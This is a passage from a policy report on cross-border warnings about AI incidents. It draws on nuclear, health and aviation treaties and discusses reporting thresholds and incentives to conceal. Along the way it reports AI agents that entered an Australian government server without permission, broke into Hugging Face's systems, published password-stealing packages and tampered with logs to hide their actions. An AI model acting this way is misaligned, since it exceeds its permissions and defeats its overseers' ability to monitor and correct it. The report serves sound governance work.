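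CIRG has not published an assessment of the secret weaknesses, and it would face limits even if asked for one. Its 21 members include researchers in Singapore and Europe, but none is listed at an institution in mainland China. Otto found nothing on the group's website about how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. The group could serve a government that already trusts American and European academics, but Beijing would probably want a say in choosing the reviewers.

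Secrecy agreements can also keep an intermediary from speaking. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have sworn secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Academic cryptographers said little in public, and the US standards agency NIST published one short statement without technical details. Agreements could allow experts to say whether a finding is valid and how urgent it is, while forbidding them to describe it. Whitehouse gave roughly this kind of assessment for Britain.

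A staged release gives information first to those who can use it to protect others, as in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. How much Anthropic released in 2026 depended on the practical danger. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. In November it consulted reviewers before publishing an impractical attack. It kept a method secret only in December, when the finding threatened encryption in use.

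The companies have not said whether or when they will publish the December method. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and a third might do the same. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) covers a report that credits Chinese models with helping to find 63 flaws in proposed Chinese standards. Those proposals were experimental, so the report does not show that Chinese models could repeat the American discoveries, but it makes the method seem less likely to stay secret for long. Governments could plan each stage around events instead of fixed dates, for example by giving defenders more details as soon as anyone else reports a similar attack.

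The mixed messages of 2 December might have been easier to avoid. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that readers variously took the NSA's statement to mean "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends". Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low the next day. By 5 December a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*).

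The official statements were compatible, but readers had to work out which one applied to them. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, while most people do not care who reads their shopping history decades from now. Adversaries can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, so the agency has reason to hurry even if nobody can use the attack yet. Deadlines also differed. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its existing target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

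Governments could agree message templates in advance, as the nuclear risk reduction centres did for missile launches. A template for a dangerous discovery might ask the sender to fill in:

- who should act, and by when
- whether anyone is known to be using the attack
- which systems are unaffected
- which recent news is unrelated
- what the sender is withholding, and when the next update will come

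The fourth line would have made clear that the NSA's warning was separate from Anthropic's paper of two days earlier, which Whitehouse and the two companies each had to explain afterwards. Fixed wording would also give readers fewer unusual phrases to help them guess the secret, but any advice specific enough to follow will still reveal something.

### Whether an unexplained warning can be credible

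The December case suggests that some people will act on a warning even when its sender refuses to explain it. Many specialists took the NSA seriously at once, and even Hurst, who doubted Valsorda's interpretation, agreed that organisations should move faster. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning was "quite rare". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, vouched for its importance after a private briefing, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own expensive changes, which is better evidence of sincerity than a statement.

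The advice was also easy to accept. Governments had been recommending post-quantum methods for years because of quantum computers, so an organisation that followed the NSA lost little if the new threat turned out to be exaggerated. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to move quickly. Shutting down a data centre over a false warning would cost far more, so a government would want stronger proof.

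Even in December, the lack of an explanation left room for suspicion. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had long known of a weakness in elliptic curves and spoke up only because AI models could now find it. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly odd changes in the agency's 2015 advice, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. But Soghoian says much of the cryptography community already regards the NSA as a malicious actor. Documents leaked in 2013 had suggested that the agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard.

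Chinese officials would have more reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a recommended replacement, because American intelligence agencies benefit when China uses weak encryption. China is already choosing its own post-quantum standards, with 119 proposals published in September 2026, and could accept the warning while rejecting the American replacement. This is a reason to keep a warning about vulnerable encryption separate from advice to adopt a particular product or standard.

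Cryptography has an unusual advantage here because a sender can sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining it. The recipient could create a new pair of keys, one public and one secret, and send only the public one. Returning the secret key would prove that the sender could break the method. The recipient would not learn how the attack works, though the time taken would give some idea of the resources it requires.

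This works only if there is enough computing power to carry out the attack. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green distinguishes attacks by how easily others can check them. Anyone can check a full attack by running its code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtler attack that only makes a break somewhat faster is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. If the December attacks still need too much computing power to run, a doubtful government would have to see the method or trust someone who has.

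## Aviation accident investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives the countries most closely involved in an air crash the right to send investigators and examine the evidence, even if they distrust the government in charge of the investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, keeps the annex up to date. The rules are meant to prevent future accidents, but they also require countries to notify other countries of a crash.

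### What Annex 13 requires

The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. It must notify, as quickly as possible, the countries where the aircraft is registered and where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based. It must also notify ICAO unless the aircraft is small. It must send these notices even if it does not yet have all the details. If a country is unaware of a serious incident that happened there, the country of registration or of the operator must inform that country.

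Both rules would have suited the Medicare case, in which OpenAI delayed its warning while it investigated and Australia did not know about the entry. But Annex 13, like the 1986 nuclear convention, places the duty on governments, and they cannot pass on information that a company has not given them.

The countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. These representatives may examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and see all relevant evidence. A country whose citizens died may send only an expert, who can visit the site but sees only the evidence the lead investigators have cleared for publication.

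Investigators must not assign blame, and their work must be separate from any court case. They must also be independent of the aviation regulator, since its own mistakes may have contributed to the accident. Countries may not publish audio from cockpit voice recorders. They may use the recordings for other purposes, such as a prosecution, only if an official authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

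The lead country sends the others a preliminary report within 30 days. It must publish the final report as soon as possible, within a year if it can, and otherwise issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The other countries can comment on the draft, and the lead country must either incorporate their comments or, if those countries want, attach them to the report. The lead country can issue urgent safety recommendations at any stage, and the recipient has 90 days to say what it will do about them.

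Annex 13 also covers near misses. It defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, differing from an accident "only in the result". Countries must investigate serious incidents involving larger aircraft, so they can learn from a fault before anyone dies. Since 26 November 2026 the annex has also applied to certified drones with remote pilots.

Countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under these rules, according to an airline industry estimate cited in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that investigators usually blame missing reports on a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down deliberately. China has still not published a final report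 on the 2022 China Eastern crash.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia led the investigation, and American experts took part because Boeing is an American company. The flight data showed that software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to their flight manuals. Indonesia published a preliminary report about a month after the crash.

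The investigators had therefore found the main danger within weeks, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

China and Indonesia grounded their 737 MAX aircraft the next day. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. The FAA reversed its position on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. China was in a trade war with the United States at the time, so its decision could be seen as political, but the evidence soon supported it.

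Those groundings did not depend on Annex 13, because a regulator can bar an aircraft from its own airspace without waiting for an investigation. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, so grounding it would have meant admitting that the agency had missed a fault. If an AI model proved dangerous, the developer's own government might be similarly slow to act against it, and other governments might have to restrict the model first. Foreign restrictions can penalize a country for reporting honestly, as the travel bans did after South Africa reported Omicron, but in 2019 the countries that grounded the 737 MAX early were right to do so.

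Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to be read in France rather than in the United States, where the aircraft had been designed. Its final report took 45 months. American and French investigators objected that it paid too little attention to how the crew had responded. The Americans published their comments separately, saying that Ethiopia had left them out of the report. Readers could therefore compare the two views even though the official procedure had failed.

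### PS752 and MH17

Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but had left its airspace open. For three days, Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the aircraft.

Some of the Iranian officials who denied that a missile had brought down the jetliner may have believed what they said. *Under pressure, Iran admits it shot down jetliner by mistake* (Karimi and Krauss, 2020) reports that the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace commander said he had told his superiors on the first morning that a missile might be responsible. Two days later the head of civil aviation still said "with certainty" that no missile was involved, and some Iranians suspected that the security forces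 had hidden the truth from civilian officials. If a military AI system malfunctioned, a civilian point of contact could similarly pass on a false denial in good faith.

Outside evidence helped end Iran's denial. Canada announced on 9 January that intelligence from several sources pointed to Iranian missiles, according to the Government of Canada's *Flight PS752* (2020), a report by former minister Ralph Goodale. Iran admitted responsibility two days later.

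Under Annex 13, Iran still led the investigation. It had a duty to read the flight recorders without delay but took more than six months. Goodale points out that Iran had nine weeks to do this before the pandemic restricted travel. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, but it was entitled only to appoint an expert. Ukraine later asked for Canada's technical help and showed it the draft report.

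*Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) gives the assessment of Canada's Transportation Safety Board. Iran said that an operator had fired without permission after a misaligned radar made the airliner look like a threat. The board found this plausible but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it and had not explained how the radar became misaligned. The board also disagreed with Iran's investigators, who maintained that military activities were outside the scope of Annex 13.

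Separate proceedings deal with blame, and they have been even slower. PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, kept by the victims' families, shows that Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case against Iran before ICAO's governing council in January 2024. The council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the case. Iran asked the ICJ (2025), the UN's court for disputes between states, to annul that decision, and the ICAO case has been on hold since.

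Ukraine took a different approach after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over its territory on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. It asked the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens, to lead the investigation. The Netherlands was hardly neutral, but nobody suspected its forces, and it had experienced investigators. The Dutch Safety Board reported 15 months later that a Russian-made Buk missile had brought the aircraft down. A separate criminal inquiry examined who had fired it, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. Russia rejected the findings.

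Ukraine had good reason to delegate the investigation, because its opponents controlled the crash site and it needed foreign governments to believe the result. Iran had more to lose from an outside investigation. Goodale therefore wants delegation to be mandatory in such cases, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. ICAO amended Annex 13 in March 2026 to address conflicts of interest, but the new guidance makes delegating an investigation or inviting foreign observers optional. ICAO expects countries to apply the changes from November 2028.

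### Who would investigate an AI incident

Annex 13's roles can be adapted to AI, with some gaps. The Medicare case is a fairly simple example.

| Role in an air accident | Possible AI counterpart | In the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Country where it happened | Where the affected computers are | Australia |
| Country of registration | None that works across borders | None |
| Country of the operator | Home of whoever ran the agent | United States |
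| Country of design | Home of the model's developer | United States |
| Country of manufacture | Home of any company that adapted the model | United States |

Under this scheme, Australia would have led the investigation and American experts would have had a right to join it. OpenAI could have advised them, as Boeing advised the American team in Indonesia. This would have suited both sides, since Australia had the server and OpenAI had nearly all the other evidence.

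Aviation's rules are harder to apply to AI models that anyone can download. If criminals adapted a Chinese model and used it against an American hospital, the operator's country might be unknown, and China, as the country of design, would be entitled to see the evidence. The United States would probably refuse to share it. China might also not want a role that implied responsibility for the attack.

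If an AI agent spread to servers in 12 countries, each could claim the right to lead the investigation. Annex 13 assigns the investigation of a crash outside any country's territory to the country where the aircraft is registered. The nearest AI equivalent would be the developer's country, but that would put a government in charge of investigating one of its most valuable companies. An agreement could instead let the affected countries choose one of themselves to lead and require the developer's country to provide evidence.

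### What would replace the flight recorder

Flight recorders are standard equipment built to survive a crash. The records of an AI agent's actions are scattered among several companies, and nobody designed them for investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their systems keep three kinds of material for investigators: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. In a case like Medicare, this material should show which commands the agent ran, what instructions and safeguards it had, and how it could reach the internet.

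Investigators would also need a snapshot, an exact copy of the model and its settings at the time of the incident. Companies often replace their models, and tests on a newer version might give misleading results. With a snapshot, investigators could repeat the same task thousands of times and measure how often the agent misbehaved, though they might not reproduce the incident exactly because a model's output varies by chance. Crash investigators cannot rerun an accident with the original aircraft in this way.

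*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines one invented incident from three positions. The model's provider can look inside the model, the company using it has a partial view, and an outside regulator can only observe its behaviour. Investigators in these positions can reach different conclusions about the same incident. The paper also proposes collecting evidence in order of how quickly it disappears, so an investigator would save a running agent's memory before copying files that will still exist next week.

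Annex 13 gives the lead investigator control of the recorders and wreckage and unhampered access to them. Few governments would let a foreign official take control of a leading company's model. Investigators could instead examine it on the developer's premises while representatives of the affected countries watch. Even the outside team that OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face intrusion had only six days on site.

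The logs would also need protection from the agents, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the July incident. Developers could send copies to storage that the agents cannot change.

### Protecting the records

The closest AI equivalent of a cockpit recording may be the messages staff send one another during an incident. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop. Investigators would want to know why, and staff might be less frank if they expected their messages to be used in court. An AI version of Annex 13 would have to specify when prosecutors could use material that staff had given to safety investigators.

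AI logs also contain material rarely found in cockpit recordings, such as users' private conversations, stolen passwords and working attack methods. Publishing it could cause more harm, so an AI rule would have to separate urgent technical warnings, which investigators could share with defenders at once, from the rest of the record.

### Whether there are enough similar events

Aviation investigators can compare many flights of the same type of aircraft over decades, but AI incidents are more varied. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's investigative infrastructure. The best-known database includes patrol robots that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, and an investigator of one would learn little from the other.

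*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review of the field, adds that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk, and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Some researchers have used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, but these inferences can be no more reliable than the reports, which often come from the press.

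The cases of 2026 suggest that some AI incidents may be similar enough for findings about one to apply to others. The Medicare entry, the Hugging Face intrusion and the false tip to the Philadelphia police all involved agents that a developer was running for its own purposes, with a route to the live internet and too little monitoring. A final report published after a year might describe a model that its developer had already retired, so the 30-day preliminary report would be more useful for AI than it is for aviation. The final report's findings about internet access, monitoring and passwords could still apply to the next model.

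### Proposals for investigation boards

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States in 2016, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. More recently, the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis has argued for similar changes to incident reporting under the EU's AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the proposed changes as separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. It warns that when the same body operates, regulates and investigates, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

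*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls aviation a useful but imperfect example for AI, because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. This objection applies more to certifying models in advance than to investigating incidents, since an investigator starts with something that has already gone wrong. Staffing may be a greater obstacle. Aviation authorities already struggle to find experts, and an AI board would have to compete for AI experts with the companies it investigated.

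In 2022 the United States set up a similar body to study major computer attacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and private companies. In a 2024 report, the board blamed Microsoft for avoidable failures that had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. Critics pointed out that the board could not compel companies to hand over evidence and that some of its members worked for rivals of the firms it reviewed. It existed under an executive order, and no law protected its independence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

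## Which AI events should trigger a warning

Nuclear, health and aviation rules each define the events that one government must report to another. States have not agreed on such a definition for AI. The closest equivalents are laws that require AI companies to report incidents to their own regulators, and any international reporting threshold will probably borrow from them.

### What companies must report

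In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
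|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Stolen model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some deception by a model of its developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services, or police or another safety agency in urgent cases | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Closely matches California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
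| EU AI Act, article 55 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act |
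| China's cyber incident reporting rules | Damage to networks or data above a set scale | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator | In force since November 2025 |

California's Senate Bill 53 sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, requiring a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York amended its act in March 2026 to align it with California's but kept its shorter deadline, IAPP reports. The Illinois law comes under the state's emergency management agency, according to KPMG. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override the reporting rules in all three states.

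China has also begun to plan explicitly for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Non-binding guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. China's deadlines in the table are by far the shortest. They come from general cybersecurity law, which applies to AI companies and banks alike, and they depend on damage to networks or data, so an escaped agent that had damaged nothing might not trigger them.

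### What the definitions miss

The Hugging Face intrusion was the first serious test of Senate Bill 53, and California decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

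That leaves the clause on deception, which seems more likely to apply because OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, measured hacking, although the broadcaster KQED reports that the exclusion covers it. The harder obstacle is that the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that no developer can judge that with confidence. A company could therefore decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

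In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, asks state agencies to recommend a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced further steps in November, but changing the definition requires new legislation.

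The EU's definition fits general-purpose models poorly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they extended it. LawAI points out that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. On the wording alone, OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report.

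The European Commission tried to fix this with guidelines that count cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment, as serious incidents. The code of practice uses similar wording, but neither document binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare entry. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty at least partly explains the difference in reporting.

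It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers unreleased models. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes a test and attacks real systems. OpenAI's research model was never meant for release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is a more natural reason for EU law to apply than the research model's. An incident involving only internal models might go unreported.

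### Whether anyone must tell a foreign government

None of these rules obliges the authority that receives a report to warn another country. California's officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The public gets an anonymised annual summary, the first due on 1 January 2027. In China, reports go up to the national internet regulator and the police. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act comes closest. It allows but does not require the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

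In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had a record of the entry by 12 August. If the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, the company would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to officials in Brussels, who would have had no duty to tell the Australian government that an AI agent had entered one of its servers.

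Many countries lack reliable domestic incident reporting to build on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found particularly large gaps in cross-border sharing of risk information.

The OECD's common reporting framework standardises descriptions of incidents, but it sets no deadline, required recipient or rule about when to use it. It would be useful after a first warning, when several governments need to compare what they know. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) said that EU incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", so European reports at least may become easy to share.

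### Harm, capability or control

A threshold based on harm is the easiest to apply because officials can count deaths or broken machines, and few people will dispute that a blackout is worth reporting. It also produces few false alarms, but the warning usually comes too late to prevent the damage. It is therefore more useful to regulators who want to learn from accidents than to neighbouring countries that need to protect themselves.

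A threshold based on capability gives the earliest warning. Developers already test whether their models could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, and some have promised to tell governments the results. Google DeepMind says it will share information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical capability level. Anthropic's policy has included a promise to notify the US government about models that need more than its basic security measures. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. These lines could give Chinese and Western companies comparable points at which to report.

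But test results can be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. A capability threshold also stops being a useful trigger once several companies have passed it, since every later model would set it off. Notices would also reveal the sender's progress. For these reasons, capability thresholds are better suited to a regular exchange between governments than to an urgent line, except when a finding puts people in immediate danger, as the cryptographic weaknesses did.

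A threshold based on loss of control falls between these two. A specific event triggers it, often before anyone suffers harm. LawAI recommends that California require reports of stolen unreleased weights, cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, "whether or not harm results". It argues that a company can observe such events but can only guess whether catastrophic risk has increased. It also wants companies to be required to maintain reasonable means of detection, so that they cannot avoid reporting by not looking.

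The weakness of this threshold is that small losses of control are common. California's emergency office might want to hear of every agent that gets around a restriction, but foreign governments would soon stop reading such reports. A low threshold would make sense for companies reporting to their own government, and a higher one for that government warning others. The government could then combine reports from several companies, since each report might seem trivial alone, before deciding whether another country needs to know.

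### A four-question test

Annex 2 of the health regulations offers a way to set the higher threshold, because its questions apply to an outbreak that nobody has seen before. An AI version might ask:

- Has the event caused serious harm, or could it do so if nobody acts?
- Did an AI system do something that its operators did not intend, or show an ability that they did not expect?
- Is there a real chance that the effects have reached, or will reach, another country?
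- Would people in another country need to do something to prevent or limit the harm?

As under the health rules, a government would have to notify if it answered yes to two of the questions. The last question changes most. In Annex 2 it asks whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade, but AI incidents often require action by people or companies abroad, such as the owner of a server or a supplier of vulnerable software. No government has adopted this test, and the answers below are one interpretation of cases whose facts are only partly public.

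| Event | Serious effect | Unexpected behaviour | Effects abroad | Others must act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare entry, as OpenAI knew it by 12 August | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warn Australia |
| OpenAI agents, 27 June | Not yet | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 13 July | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Probably | Warn |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Warn |
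| Theft of a frontier model's weights (invented case) | Depends on the model | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The Medicare intrusion clearly warranted a warning, although it did so little damage that a test based on harm would not have required one. An American company's agent was in an Australian government server without permission, and only Australian staff could fix the flaw. The US government could have warned Australia in mid-August if OpenAI had told it about the intrusion.

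Whether the activity of OpenAI's agents met the test depends on the date. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using a message board to move around the company's own network. This was unexpected behaviour, but not by itself a reason to call another government. A colleague who remembered that agents had reached the internet without permission in May might have concluded that the condition on effects abroad was met too. By 13 July the agents had run code on another company's servers, which met the test, although OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Somebody would have to apply the test again whenever new facts arrived and bring together facts that different teams held.

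The cryptographic findings easily meet the test, although they would not count as AI incidents under definitions that require an AI system to have malfunctioned or led to damage. The test does not help with the harder decision of how much to reveal, or distinguish between allies and rivals.

Theft of model weights is the most awkward case. Suppose an American company discovers that somebody has copied the weights of an unreleased model, which has done nothing unusual. The company does not know who has the file or which country it is in, and foreign officials could do little more than watch for signs of its use. A warning might also go to the government that ordered the theft, revealing that the company had noticed. Gomez and colleagues, by contrast, treat theft of weights as a clear case for escalation.

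The International Health Regulations list a few diseases, such as smallpox, that governments must report without first working through the usual screening questions. An AI agreement could have a similar list, perhaps starting with the theft of a frontier model's weights and a model that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. It would still need a rule for incidents in which a government suspects another state, such as letting it delay notifying any state it has specific grounds to blame. A state could abuse that exception, but without it few governments would accept the list.

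The question about effects abroad also needs tightening. An agent with internet access might reach almost any country, so a cautious official would always answer yes, and a yes to any other question would then trigger a warning. Governments could require evidence that points to a particular foreign system or group of victims, or they could require three yes answers instead of two. On the readings above, the Medicare entry, the Hugging Face intrusion and the cryptographic findings would still trigger a warning, but whether the stolen weights did would depend entirely on the list. Before adopting either change, governments could give the same past cases to duty officers in different countries and see how often they agreed.

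### False alarms

Even an accurate test will produce mostly false alarms if emergencies are rare. Suppose a government's duty office receives 1,000 reports of AI events in a year, and 5 of them warrant a warning to another country. A test that catches 90% of those will find 4 or 5. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 995, it will produce about 50 false alarms. The office would send roughly one warning a week, and only about one in 12 would be warranted.

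These figures are invented, but they are useful for comparing designs. In the last row, a second team checks everything the first test flags, removing 80% of the false alarms but wrongly discarding 5% of the true alarms.

| Test | True warnings a year | False alarms a year | Emergencies missed | Share of warnings that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 4.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 8% |
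| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 3 | 10 | 2 | 23% |
| 90% and 5%, then a second check | 4.3 | 10 | 0.7 | 30% |

Cutting wrong flags from 5% to 1% helps greatly if the test still catches 90% of emergencies. In practice a stricter test usually misses more, as in the third row, where two emergencies a year go without a warning. The second check gets nearly the same result as the better test, and governments could set it up without having to invent that test first. However, it delays the warning. A three-hour delay may be acceptable for a stolen file, but an agent moving through a power company's network could do a great deal in that time.

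WHO has a similar ratio, with only about one in 700 of the events that reached it between 2007 and 2022 becoming an international emergency. Most of the others were real outbreaks that needed some attention, and WHO could deal with them quietly. An AI notification system would also need a quiet way to handle ordinary cases.

How many false alarms governments can tolerate depends on the action requested. Checking a list of ten internet addresses takes a foreign cybersecurity team an hour, so 11 false warnings for every true one would be acceptable. Disconnecting a data centre could cost its owner millions, and after a few mistaken requests nobody would comply. A rival government might also see repeated false alarms as an attempt to waste its time or learn how it reacts.

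### Severity scales

A severity scale could separate requests that require little from those that require a lot, but neither the OECD's categories nor INES, the nuclear scale, determines who must be told. The EU code's deadlines work as a rough scale of urgency. Companies have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 to report a death, which makes sense if the purpose is to stop damage that is still spreading, though it looks odd as a ranking of harm.

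The World Internet Conference also separates urgency from consequences. It recommends prompt containment for harms that occur often and spread fast, longer monitoring for those that build up slowly, and safeguards before release where the consequences may be hard to reverse. For warnings between states, this suggests two ratings instead of one: the harm so far, and the worst that could plausibly happen in the next few days. While the agents were still active, the Hugging Face intrusion would have scored low on the first and much higher on the second, a difference that a single rating could not have shown.

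LawAI advises that California should be able to add new categories by regulation, without waiting for a new law. The same advice applies to scales. A scale based on the AI agents of 2026 could be out of date within a year, and renegotiating a treaty would take longer. Countries could agree on the purpose of each level and let technical staff revise the examples.

Governments would also have to agree on how to number severity levels. The US government rates cyber incidents from 0 to 5, with 5 the most serious, whereas China's emergency responses run from IV up to I, with I the most serious. An American duty officer who received a "level 1" alert from Beijing could mistake it for a minor event.

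## Why states and companies delay or conceal

An agreed threshold is useful only if the people who know about an event apply it honestly and quickly. Some states and companies stay silent because a warning would do them more harm than good. Others have not noticed the event, or their staff are waiting for a superior's approval. These failures can look alike from abroad but need different remedies.

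### A simple model of reporting

Suppose a government cares only about limiting its own losses. It will report a dangerous event if:

help + (chance of being found out × penalty for concealment) > cost of reporting

A government that reports an emergency can get help from other countries, such as vaccines, engineers or money. But it also faces trade and travel bans and embarrassment, and its warning may reveal information to a rival. If it conceals the emergency and others find out, they will impose the bans it hoped to avoid, and it will also lose trust and face any extra punishment. The government has to estimate its chance of being found out, and its estimate may be wrong.

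A hypothetical country has an outbreak of a new disease. Reporting it would bring $20 million in medical help but cost $100 million in lost trade and tourism. The government thinks it has a 30% chance of being found out if it says nothing, in which case it would lose $150 million. Reporting would leave it $80 million worse off, while silence would cost it $45 million on average, so it stays silent. The table changes one condition at a time. Bans count towards both the cost of reporting and the penalty for being found out, so both figures change in the last two rows.

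| Condition ($ million) | Help | Chance × penalty | Total | Cost of reporting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 30% × 150 = 45 | 65 | 100 | Stay silent |
| Better monitoring | 20 | 60% × 150 = 90 | 110 | 100 | Report |
| More help | 60 | 30% × 150 = 45 | 105 | 100 | Report |
| Heavier penalty | 20 | 30% × 300 = 90 | 110 | 100 | Report |
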